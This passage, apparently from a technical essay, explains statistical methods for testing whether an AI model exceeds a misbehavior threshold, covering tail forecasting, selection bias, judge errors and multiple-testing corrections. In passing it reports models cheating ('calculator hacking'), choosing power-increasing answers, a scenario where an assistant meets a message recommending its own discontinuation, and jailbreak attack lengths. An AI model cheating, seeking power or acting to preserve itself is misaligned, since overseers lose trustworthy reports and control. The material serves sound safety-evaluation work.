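The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which log *S* is very nearly a straight line at high scores. They don't prove this assumption, but justify it by analogy with the scaling laws of model training and by how well it works.

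Suppose testers try 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 0.01% and the tenth highest is 0.0001%, and the fitted line passes through both. The table shows the line's predictions.

| Number of queries, *n* | Score, ψ | Forecast worst elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

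No query in the test came close to a 5% line, but the forecast crosses that line at about 590,000 queries. The model and the distribution are the same in every row, so "the worst configuration we would expect to see" has a definite rate only for a stated number of queries, *n*.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude and the average was 1.7, the rest must have missed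 by at least 3.5 orders on average. But the method underestimated the true value only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

Most of those tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer. Another experiment, more relevant to configurations, used 100,000 model-written system prompts for assistants with various jobs and personalities. The researchers measured how often each prompt led a model to pick a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as one that would increase its own power. Forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. On questions where no tested prompt had pushed the misaligned answer above 50%, where a forecast is most useful, the errors were 14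 and 18 points, respectively.

All of this assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model. Their forecasts therefore suit a red line about many ordinary users better than one about a determined attacker.

### Choosing the reference distribution

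*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) builds a reference distribution from real use at OpenAI. The researchers take conversations that people had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. The analysis covers about 1.3 million conversations across four model releases. This is a good source if the named group is ordinary ChatGPT users, but it would be a poor one for deploying companies, because the researchers left out traffic from business accounts, the coding agent Codex and the API, through which other companies build products on the models.

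The researchers mainly estimate an average rate, not a worst case. For most behaviors, their forecast was within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For one kind of cheating in GPT-5.4, which they call "calculator hacking", they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but later found 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked. A reference distribution with accurate prompts can therefore still give badly wrong estimates if the simulated environment is inaccurate. The researchers also set their threshold for detecting new misbehavior at about 0.003% of traffic, so anything rarer could go unnoticed.

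Different prompt distributions can also give very different rates for the same model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* uses random strings of tokens as prompts, and a small "surrogate" model determines which strings are likely. With one surrogate, 54.5% of prompts led Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 to write at least 20,000 tokens. With another surrogate, 0.93% did. Both estimates can be correct because each surrogate defines a different quantity. Models can be compared fairly when the surrogate is the same. In one such comparison, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached that length on 1.3% of prompts, against 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. The researchers warn against treating any of these figures as rates in real use.

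The same work argues against replacing random draws with a search for the most extreme failures, as automated attack tools do. Such a search "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation" because it can show where and how a model fails, but not how likely the failing region is under a distribution chosen beforehand. Jones and colleagues add that a search can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss others by searching in the wrong place.

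This objection is strong for a red line about accidents. If testers find one bad prompt after a million rounds of optimization, they still don't know whether customers will encounter anything like it once a day or once a century. The objection is much weaker for a red line about attackers, since attackers don't choose prompts at random.

### Small changes in wording

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to measure low elicitation probabilities with less computation. They build an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, and sample answers from that version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, so an answer that is 1,000 times likelier under the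 unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero. The average weight across all sampled answers is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate of harmful answers.

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

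Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewordings shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For example, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million. For one rewording with practically the same meaning, it was 19%. That estimate may be somewhat inflated because it is the highest of 25, but sampling error could hardly explain a 200,000-fold difference. Direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

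If *C* includes a request, it should also include the ways people would naturally rephrase it. Otherwise a developer could pass by testing one lucky wording. The number of rephrasings also matters. Angell and colleagues give the probability that the worst of *n* draws is above the line as 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*, where *s* is the share of configurations in the distribution that are above it. With *s* at one in 100,000, that is about 1% for 1,000 draws, 63% for 100,000 and more than 99.99% for a million.

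### Judging particular configurations

Temperature is the easiest case. If deploying companies can choose any temperature from 0 to 1, the whole range belongs in their *C*, since changing a number takes no effort. If chat users can't change it, only the product's own setting belongs in theirs. A developer that caps the temperature therefore shrinks the reachable set, provided that it keeps the weights private. Testers need to cover the range because testing only one setting can miss failures. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable next token, Angell and colleagues got a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, they got at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of the requests. This doesn't show that temperature 1 is worse on average, but many of those failures could not have appeared at the other setting.

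Pressured scenarios are harder to classify because often nobody sets them up. The scenario in which an office assistant comes across a message recommending its own discontinuation belongs in *C* if the deployment could produce every element of it, and a company that reviews its software could easily produce such a message. The scenario doesn't belong if it also requires access to the payroll system and the product has none. Being contrived is not enough to exclude a scenario, and neither is being rare, since rare failures add up over a large deployment. A red line that discounts rare scenarios should name a reference distribution and an *n*, so that testers don't have to decide case by case which ones feel realistic.

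Suppose a company's system prompt tells the model to answer as a ruthless sea captain who never admits defeat, and the developer's terms allow it. A tester who invented this prompt can't show that any company will use those exact words. But many companies write system prompts, some of them will want strange characters, and writing such a prompt takes very little effort. The prompt and its natural rewordings therefore belong in *C* for deploying companies. The terms may also allow a random string of tokens, but a company has no reason to write one, so it belongs in *C* only if the named group includes people who search for such strings or copy them.

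A jailbreak belongs in *C* if the group includes attackers who could find or copy it within the effort limit. A jailbreak that took a specialist team a month to find is out of reach for people limited to 1,000 queries until it leaks. Defenses can raise the effort required without removing the configuration. In Wolf and colleagues' model, a protective system prompt lengthens the attack that is guaranteed to work, roughly in proportion to the prompt's own length. Sampling *n* replies and showing only the best-behaved one adds only (log *n*)/β sentences to the attack, about 1.4 when *n* is 1,000 and β is 5. A rate obtained with a jailbreak may be a poor guide to what the model tends to do unprovoked. That may justify a separate limit for attackers, but the configuration is still reachable.

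Fine-tuning is different because it changes the model's weights, and the worst-case rate is defined for a fixed model version. A fine-tuned model therefore has its own worst-case rate. Including unlimited fine-tuning in *C* would also bring back the problem of the unrestricted case, since enough training on bad examples can make almost any model misbehave. Wolf and colleagues used such training to get their stand-in for *P*₋. If the developer keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning, fine-tuning should stay out of *C*. If the developer sells fine-tuning or publishes the weights, customers can easily modify the model, so the red line needs a separate limit for modified versions, with its own budget. For example, it could limit the highest rate that anyone could produce with $1,000 of training.

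## How a search misstates the worst-case rate

Even when the reachable set is well defined, testers can try only a small part of it and run each configuration a limited number of times. The highest measured rate can therefore be too high because of noise, or too low because the search missed the worst configuration. These errors can partly cancel, so a highest measured rate close to the worst-case rate may still come from the wrong configuration.

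### Splitting the error

Let *p̂*(*ĉ*) be the measured rate of the configuration that the search returned, *p*(*ĉ*) its true rate, and *M* the highest true rate among all the configurations tested. The error of the highest measured rate, compared with the worst-case rate *W*, is

*p̂*(*ĉ*) − *W* = [*p̂*(*ĉ*) − *p*(*ĉ*)] + [*p*(*ĉ*) − *M*] + [*M* − *W*].

The difference *p̂*(*ĉ*) − *p*(*ĉ*) comes from noise in the tests of the configuration found. It can be positive or negative in a single search, but its average, the selection bias, is positive because noise that raises a configuration's measured rate also makes testers more likely to pick it.

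The other two differences together make up the search shortfall. Both are zero or negative, because the configuration found can't be worse than the worst one tested, which can't be worse than the worst one reachable.

In the earlier example with 1,000 configurations, the worst-case rate was 10%, and the testers measured 7% in a configuration whose true rate was 3%. If the worst of their 40 configurations had a true rate of 6%, the three differences are +4 percentage points (7% minus 3%), −3 points (3% minus 6%) and −4 points (6% minus 10%). These add up to −3, so the testers understated the worst-case rate by 3 points even though they overstated the rate of the configuration they reported by 4.

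Running each configuration more times reduces the noise and helps testers pick the right one from those they tried, but it doesn't help with configurations they didn't try.

### Forty equally safe configurations

In the simplest case, there is no search shortfall because every reachable configuration has the same true misbehavior rate of 2%. The worst-case rate is therefore also 2%, well below a red line of 5%. Testers try 40 configurations, 100 times each.

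Each configuration has a 94.9% chance of showing fewer than five failures. If the results are independent, the probability that all 40 stay below five is 0.949^40, or about 12%. There is therefore about an 88% chance that at least one configuration shows a failure rate of 5% or more, and a 46% chance that at least one shows a rate above 5%.

The expected highest measured rate is about 5.5%, so the selection bias is 3.5 points. The highest count is exactly five in 41% of searches, six in 31%, and seven or more in 15%. Each measurement is unbiased on its own, and the average of all 40 measured rates is the true rate of 2%, so the bias comes entirely from reporting only the highest.

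If the noise is normally distributed, the selection bias among configurations with the same true rate is the standard error times the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws, where *K* is the number of configurations. This multiplier is about 1.03 for four configurations, 1.77 for 16 and 2.16 for 40. With a standard error of 1.4 points, the bias for 40 configurations would be 3.0 points. The exact figure is higher because failure counts near zero are skewed upward. A configuration that averages two failures can't have fewer than zero, but it can have six or seven.

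Selective reporting can inflate a rate even without a search. If testers run a single configuration with a true rate of 2% but report the measured rate only when it is 5% or more, the reported rate will average 5.4%.

### Varying the example

The table changes one feature of the example at a time. All differences are averages, in percentage points.

| Case | Worst-case rate | Selection bias | Shortfall from picking the wrong configuration | Shortfall from not testing the worst | Expected highest measured rate |
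|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 configurations at 2%, 100 runs each | 2% | +3.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.5% |
| One of the 40 is at 8% | 8% | +1.5 | −1.2 | 0 | 8.3% |
| An untested configuration is at 20% | 20% | +3.5 | 0 | −18 | 5.5% |
| 400 configurations | 2% | +5.2 | 0 | 0 | 7.2% |
| 1,000 runs each | 2% | +1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Results with a correlation of 0.5 | 2% | about +2.5 | 0 | 0 | about 4.5% |

When one configuration misbehaves at a rate of 8% and the rest at 2%, the search picks the 8% configuration about 79% of the time, if the testers break ties at random. Otherwise it picks a 2% configuration that misbehaved unusually often in testing. The chosen configuration therefore has an average true rate of 6.8% and an average measured rate of 8.3%. The measured rate is only 0.3 points above the worst-case rate, but this is partly an accident, because two larger errors nearly cancel. The search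 overstates the chosen configuration's true rate by 1.5 points on average, and that true rate averages 1.2 points below the worst case.

Selection bias is smaller here than in the original example because the worst configuration stands out, so luck has less influence on the choice. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same effect in business decisions, where a manager picks the option with the highest estimated value and is then disappointed. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper gives the average overstatement for three options, measured in standard deviations of the noise. When the true values are equal, the overstatement is 0.85 and the chance of picking the best option is 33%. When neighboring options are three standard deviations apart, the overstatement is 0.07 and the chance of picking the best is 98%. At one standard deviation apart, the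 overstatement is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first published, so a moderate lead protects against the bias less than the original paper implied.

If the reachable set also includes an untested configuration with a true rate of 20%, the testers' data look the same as in the original example, because they never ran that configuration. The highest measured rate still averages 5.5%, which is above the 2% true rate of the configuration it came from but far below the worst-case rate of 20%. Removing the selection bias would lower the estimate to 2%, even further from the worst-case rate. The 4,000 runs would not reveal the problem, although testers could try to forecast the rates of untested configurations from those they had tested.

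With 400 configurations instead of 40, the expected highest measured rate rises to 7.2%, and with 4,000 it rises to about 8.7%. The growth slows but doesn't stop. A wider search is more likely to include the worst configuration, but it also inflates the reported rate more.

The inflation is much greater if the testers have a fixed number of runs to divide up. With 4,000 runs and a true rate of 2% everywhere, the expected highest measured rate depends on how they spread the runs:

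| Configurations | Runs per configuration | Expected highest measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 40 | 100 | 5.5% |
| 400 | 10 | 23% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 100% |

If each configuration is run once, a single failure gives it a misbehavior rate of 100%, so the figure in the last row means only that the model misbehaved at least once.

Ten times as many runs per configuration reduce the selection bias from 3.5 percentage points to 1.0, because the standard error shrinks by a factor of about three. The chance that any of the 40 configurations reaches a measured rate of 5% falls from 88% to less than one in a million.

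**Correlated results.** Testers may use the same 100 office tasks in every configuration. If those tasks happen to prompt more misbehavior than most, all 40 measured rates will be too high. An error that all configurations share can't make one look worse than another, so it doesn't add to selection bias. In *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, Tan, Simon and Witten (2014) consider normally distributed estimates with equal true values and the same correlation ρ between every pair. They prove that this correlation multiplies the bias by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would therefore reduce a bias of 3.5 points to about 2.5.

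Shared errors cause a different problem, though. If the errors had a correlation of 1, all 40 measured rates would be identical, with no selection bias. But about 5% of the time, all 40 would be at 5% or more, and testers might mistake one unlucky draw of tasks for 40 separate confirmations.

### Why no rule for estimating the maximum is always right

The two errors within the tested set also arise when companies compare advertisements or tune machine-learning systems. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) analyzes the general problem, comparing two estimators of the highest true value among several options (*M* above). One is the highest measured value. The other is a held-out estimate, which uses some of the data to pick an option and the rest to measure it. A fresh retest is the simplest held-out estimate. Cross-validation is a more complex one that splits the data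 several ways and averages the results.

If each estimate is right on average, the highest of them does not underestimate *M* on average. The measured rate of the truly worst configuration averages *M*. The highest measured rate is always at least as high as that configuration's measured rate, so its average must be at least *M* too. The two averages are equal only if the truly worst configuration always has the highest measured rate.

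A held-out estimate never overestimates *M* on average. It comes from runs independent of those used to choose the configuration, so the selection doesn't bias it upward. Its average is the average of the true rates, weighted by each configuration's chance of being chosen. This can't exceed *M*, the largest true rate, and equals *M* only if the search always picks a configuration whose true rate is *M*.

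The held-out estimate removes the selection bias but keeps the shortfall that comes from picking a configuration other than the worst one. The highest measured rate includes both errors, and on average the selection bias is at least as large as the shortfall. When all 40 configurations have a true rate of 2%, the search can't pick the wrong one, so the held-out estimate is unbiased, while the highest measured rate is 3.5 points too high.

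Neither result makes the highest measured rate a safe upper estimate of *W*, because van Hasselt's results cover only the options tested. The held-out result still applies to *W*, since *M* is never above *W*. On average, a fresh retest therefore doesn't overestimate the worst-case rate, however badly the testers searched, as long as they correctly identify which runs misbehaved.

Van Hasselt cites proofs that, for normally distributed data and several other common kinds, no formula gets *M* right on average in every case. For counts of misbehaving runs, the argument is short. With a fixed number of runs, the probability of any set of counts is a polynomial in the true rates, so any estimator's average is too. But the larger of two true rates isn't a polynomial. As one rate rises past the other, the maximum goes from flat to rising, which puts a corner in its graph, and polynomials have no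 corners. So any formula must be biased for some combination of true rates, and testers can't know in advance whether they are dealing with one of those combinations.

The held-out estimate can also be more biased than the highest measured rate. If one configuration has a true rate of 8% and the rest have 2%, the highest measured rate overstates the worst-case rate by 0.3 points on average, while a fresh retest of the configuration that produced it understates the worst-case rate by 1.2 points. The retest is unbiased for the configuration it tests, but testers sometimes pick the wrong one. If they use some of the original 100 runs for the retest, they will pick the wrong one more often, and the retest will understate the worst-case rate by more.

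In Van Hasselt's simulations, the best choice of estimator depended heavily on the setting. One simulation divided 300,000 website visitors equally among advertisements with true click rates spread evenly from 2% to 5%. The highest measured click rate was the most accurate estimator with 30 advertisements and 10,000 visitors each, but the least accurate with 3,000 advertisements and 100 visitors each. Searches for misbehavior often resemble the second case, with many configurations, few runs each and low rates.

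He advises calculating both estimates, since they are more likely to be accurate if they are close together. He warns against averaging them when they differ, because the true maximum may be much closer to one than the other. For a red line, even close estimates would provide no information about the configurations that nobody tested.

### Selecting for the judge's mistakes

The calculations so far assume that testers know which runs misbehaved. In large test campaigns, another language model often makes that decision, and this judge can be wrong. Let TPR be the share of misbehaving runs that the judge flags (the true positive rate) and FPR the share of innocent runs that it flags (the false positive rate). For a configuration with true rate *p*, the expected measured rate is

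TPR·*p* + FPR·(1 − *p*).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to show that an imperfect judge inflates true rates below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR) and deflates those above it. A judge that catches 90% of misbehavior and wrongly flags 3% of innocent runs inflates every rate below 23%, which includes most rates relevant to a red line of 5%. It turns a true rate of 2% into 4.7%, because false alarms from the many innocent runs outnumber real detections. With this judge, the expected highest measured rate in the 40-configuration example would be nearly 10%, five times the true rate.

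A search makes this worse if the judge's accuracy varies between configurations. Imagine that all 40 configurations have a true misbehavior rate of 2%, and that the judge catches every case. It raises no false alarms in 39 of them, but in the other, where the system prompt tells the model to talk like a ruthless sea captain, it flags 6% of harmless replies as misbehavior. That configuration's expected measured rate is 7.9%, so the search will usually pick it.

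The counts would look almost the same as if one configuration really misbehaved 8% of the time. A fresh retest with the same judge wouldn't tell the two cases apart, because on average it removes the part of the difference between the measured and true rates that comes from sampling noise, but not the part that comes from judge error. Even 10,000 new runs would give about 7.9% again, with a small standard error that makes the wrong number look well established.

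Solving the relation for *p* gives the true rate as (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The correction needs the judge's error rates in the configuration the search found, not its average rates. Averaged over all 40 configurations, the judge's false positive rate is only 0.15%, and using that figure would reduce the measured rate from 7.9% to 7.7%. Estimating the right error rates requires checking the judge's decisions in the selected configuration, for example by having people read a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged runs.

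Missed cases can also hide a dangerous configuration. If a configuration misbehaves 20% of the time but the judge detects only one case in ten, its measured rate is 2%, and it looks no worse than similar configurations. Testers who tried the worst configuration would still overlook it, which adds to the search shortfall.

There is evidence that searches collect false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels for the outputs of several jailbreak methods on several models. The judges' accuracy varied with the method and the model. A method that samples many responses and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful benefited especially from false alarms, since each extra response gives the judge another chance to make one. In one comparison, this method had the highest reported success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest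 afterward.

The human labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw only outputs that an initial judge had flagged as harmful. The results are therefore much better evidence about false alarms than about missed cases, and the judges might do better on a more ordinary mix of outputs. Adding more judges may not fix the errors, because for some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still often wrong.

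### How large the bias is in practice

The best measurements of selection bias in language-model testing concern performance scores rather than misbehavior rates. The models on a leaderboard correspond to configurations, and the top score to the highest measured rate. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess down to match the full benchmark's lower noise.

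The estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and was above one point on seven of the benchmarks. The largest figure came from a benchmark with 50 tasks, and the smallest from one with 988. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. This is small, but seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller.

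If all 173 entries had been equally good and their results independent, the inflation would have been nearly 5 points. Two of the effects in the 40-configuration example probably explain most of the difference. Many entries were too far behind to win by luck, and all attempted the same tasks, so their scores tended to rise and fall together.

To test their correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half, picked the leader on one half and scored it on the other. The leader's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average across benchmarks, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. In simulations with known true scores, the correction reduced the average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. It can leave some bias or overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise. It also treats the recorded answers and grades as fixed, so it doesn't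 account for the extra noise from rerunning the models or for mistakes by the judge.

Searching over prompts is closer to what red-line testers do. On exam questions in math and law, Zhang and colleagues found that the best prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference score on average, depending on the subject and search method. Some of that gap is a real advantage of the better prompts, because the reference gives nearly equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist. The researchers got a better indication of the selection bias by picking the best prompt on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half. Averaged over ten splits, this score differed from the original by only 0.7 to 0.9 points.

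The bias can be far larger when the test set is small and the search reuses it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds. In each round, a model proposed four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a fixed set of questions. They also scored the final version on 600 questions the loop had never used. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

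The researchers found a similar problem in GEPA, an existing prompt-optimization tool. With 16 selection questions, its scores implied a 38.8-point improvement on one classification task, but the real improvement was 19.2 points. On a set of math problems, the scores implied a 6.2-point improvement for a prompt that was 0.9 points worse than the original.

Hu and Tang also give a formula for the bias when the candidates really differ. If the true values have a standard deviation of *s* and each candidate's own noise has a standard deviation of *e*, the best-scoring candidate's value is too high by

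κ·*e*²/√(*s*² + *e*²)

on average, where κ is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws. With no real differences, this is the simple κ·*e* from the 40-configuration example. If the real differences are as large as the noise, the bias is about 30% smaller. The formula assumes normal distributions and a fresh set of questions.

Reusing the questions breaks that assumption. Each round starts from a version selected partly because it got lucky on the same questions in earlier rounds, so luck can build up. In the cases where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicted. Automated attack tools that repeatedly modify their most successful prompt and score each version on the same small set of tasks could have the same problem when they report a misbehavior rate.

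When Hu and Tang scored the loops' starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, the reported improvement was no longer biased, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error was noise, and it was still as large as many of the improvements they were trying to measure.

These figures don't carry over directly to a red line. A score near 50% on 16 questions has a standard error of 12.5 points, while a 2% misbehavior rate over 100 runs has a standard error of 1.4. The bias is therefore usually smaller in percentage points for rare misbehavior, but it can be much larger relative to the true rate. Adding 0.9 points to a score of 79% makes little difference, but adding 3.5 points to a misbehavior rate of 2% nearly triples it and puts it over a 5% red line. Selection bias also makes the winner of a leaderboard look better than it is, whereas it makes a model tested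 against a red line look worse.

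## Testing whether a red line is crossed or respected

A red line is crossed if any reachable configuration has a misbehavior rate above the line. Otherwise, it is respected. Testers can prove a crossing by finding one such configuration, but showing that the line is respected requires evidence about every reachable configuration, so the two claims need different tests.

The calculations here keep the 5% line and the 40 configurations, and set an error level of 5% for each claim, so if a claim is false, testers who follow the procedure will make it at most 5% of the time. The first calculations also assume that the 40 configurations are the whole reachable set and that the judge makes no mistakes.

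### Showing that a line is crossed

Suppose testers choose one configuration before seeing any results and run it 100 times. If its true failure rate is 5%, it will fail nine or more times in 6.3% of such tests and ten or more times in 2.8%. Ten failures are therefore enough to show that the red line is crossed at the 5% significance level.

That threshold is too low for the highest of 40 counts. If all 40 configurations have a true rate of exactly 5% and their results are independent, at least one will show ten or more failures 68% of the time. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) gives the general rule that the error level needs a correction when any one of several positive results would be enough to support a claim, because each test is another chance to make the claim wrongly.

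The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the error level by the number of tests. Here each configuration gets 5%/40, or 0.125%. A configuration exactly on the line shows 13 or more failures 0.146% of the time, which is just above that limit, and 14 or more 0.046% of the time. The corrected test therefore needs 14 failures in 100 runs to conclude that a configuration crosses the line. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) gives a short proof that the correction works. The probability that at least one test gives a false positive can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, which is at most 40 × 0.125% = 5%. This holds even if the 40 results are correlated.

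The correction makes real crossings hard to detect. With 100 runs per configuration, one with a true failure rate of 8% reaches the required 14 failures less than 3% of the time, while one with a true rate of 20% does so 95% of the time. The test can therefore reliably detect only large violations, and the 7 failures in the invented report are half the number required.

### Showing that a line is respected

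To claim that a red line is respected, testers have to assume that each configuration is above the line until its results show otherwise. A configuration with a true failure rate of 5% has a 3.7% chance of showing at most one failure in 100 runs, and an 11.8% chance of showing at most two. Each configuration can therefore fail at most once in 100 runs for the claim to hold.

This threshold needs no correction for the number of configurations. Suppose configuration 23 is above the line, so the model should not be cleared. Testers would wrongly clear it only if they saw at most one failure in each of the 40 configurations, including number 23. The chance of that is no higher than the chance that number 23 passes its own test, which is below 5%. Adding configurations only adds tests that the model has to pass. In the terms of *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*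 (2026), there is only a "single opportunity" for error.

Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle. *Familial inference* (2022) credits it to Berger (1982) and contrasts it with Roy's union-intersection test of 1953, which has the same form as the crossing test. Schultzberg and colleagues use both at Spotify to decide whether to release a product change. The change has to improve at least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, so they correct the error level for those tests. It also has to keep every guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, within a tolerated loss, so those tests need no correction.

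A safe model can easily fail to clear. A configuration with a true failure rate of 2% shows at most one failure only 40% of the time. If all 40 configurations had that rate and their results were independent, the chance that every one would show at most one failure is about two in ten quadrillion. Even if every true rate were 0.1%, the model would fail to clear 17% of the time.

With 1,000 runs per configuration, clearing becomes feasible. The table shows how many failures each test requires or allows.

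| Test at the 5% error level | 100 runs each | 1,000 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing, one configuration chosen in advance | At least 10 | At least 63 |
| Crossing, any of 40 configurations | At least 14 in one of them | At least 73 in one of them |
| Clearing, all 40 configurations | At most 1 in every one | At most 38 in every one |

If all 40 true rates are 2%, the model now passes 99.6% of the time. If they are all 3%, it passes only about 8% of the time, despite being well within the limit. Schultzberg and colleagues show that this kind of claim requires correcting the chance of missing a true result rather than the chance of accepting a false one. For a model with rates of 3% to pass at least 80% of the time, each configuration can have at most a 0.5% chance of failing its test, which takes roughly 1,600 runs per configuration, or 64,000 in total.

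The test is also stricter than its error level suggests. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) notes that with two independent tests whose claims are both false, the chance of passing both is the error level squared, or 0.25% instead of 5%. Relaxing the individual tests to compensate, as work cited in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* suggests, would be a mistake for a red line. A proof in *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) shows that the error can reach the full level when one condition is right at its limit and the tests of the others are practically certain to pass. This can happen with a model that has one bad configuration and 39 very safe ones, which the clearing test has to catch.

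Many results will show neither that a red line was crossed nor that it was respected. With 1,000 runs each, a highest count between 39 and 72 failures is too low to show a crossing and too high to clear the model. The same is true of the 7 failures in 100 runs. Neither a developer nor a critic can treat a lack of proof for one claim as proof of the other.

### Clearing only some of the configurations

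Suppose three of the 40 configurations fail the clearing test, and the developer disables them and declares the other 37 safe. That claim needs a statistical correction, because the developer picked the 37 by their results and any of them might have passed by luck. Dividing the error level by 40 makes this correction and lowers the allowed number of failures in 1,000 runs from 38 to 29.

Williams and colleagues apply a similar correction when they check a new OpenAI model for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. Before the analysis, they set an upper limit on the number of new kinds and a total error budget of 5%, then divide the budget by that limit. They define the detectable rate as the lowest rate at which a kind of misbehavior would be likely to appear at least a set number of times in their sample. They could skip the division if they only wanted to know whether any kind exceeds that rate.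 Their correction supports the stronger conclusion that the audit probably missed none of the kinds above that rate, even if it found some.

### When the runs are not independent

The binomial thresholds assume that runs are independent. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether AI agents that refuse harmful requests in text also avoid harmful tool calls, ran each configuration three times with the same scenario text. The researchers point out that these runs are positively correlated, which makes their significance tests too lenient. When they kept only one randomly chosen run per configuration, 13 of the 16 comparisons that had survived a Bonferroni correction remained significant.

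The effect can be large when failures concentrate on a few tasks. Suppose testers run each of 100 tasks ten times, for 1,000 runs in total, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5. These runs provide about as much information about the failure rate over the wider mix of tasks as 180 independent runs would. Running 1,000 different tasks once each avoids the problem.

### Retesting with fresh runs

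Testers can avoid most of the cost of the crossing correction by separating the search from the test. A fresh retest has five steps:

1. Fix the model version, the definition of misbehavior, the judge and the line.
2. Search for a bad configuration by any method, including an automated attack that changes its prompt after every result.
3. Choose one configuration and write down its exact settings, the number of new runs and the number of failures that will count as a crossing.
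4. Run it on newly drawn tasks from the same mix, so that neither lucky outputs nor lucky tasks carry over from the search.
5. Count the failures in the new runs only, and compare that count with the threshold.

With 1,000 new runs, the threshold is 63 failures, the same as for a configuration chosen in advance. If no reachable configuration is above the line, the one the search returned isn't either, so it will reach 63 failures at most 3.8% of the time, however many configurations the testers tried first. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) stresses that this approach works even after an improvised search, because the new data are independent of the data that guided the choice.

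In the example with one configuration at 8% and 39 at 2%, the search picks the 8% configuration about 79% of the time. When it does, the retest finds at least 63 failures 98% of the time, so the testers prove the crossing about 78% of the time with 5,000 runs in total. The one-stage test would need 40,000 runs to do about as well (81%).

Retesting a shortlist can help if the search often picks the wrong configuration. The 8% configuration is among the five with the most failures about 95% of the time. If the testers retest all five, they must divide the error level by five, which raises the threshold to 68 failures. They then prove the crossing about 88% of the time, using 9,000 runs.

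A retest would also settle most of the uncertainty in the invented report. If the configuration that failed 7 of 100 runs has a true failure rate of 7%, it will fail at least 63 of 1,000 new runs 82% of the time. If its true rate is 3%, it will almost never fail that many. A retest of only 100 runs would be much less useful because the threshold would be ten failures, and even a configuration with a true rate of 8% reaches that only 28% of the time.

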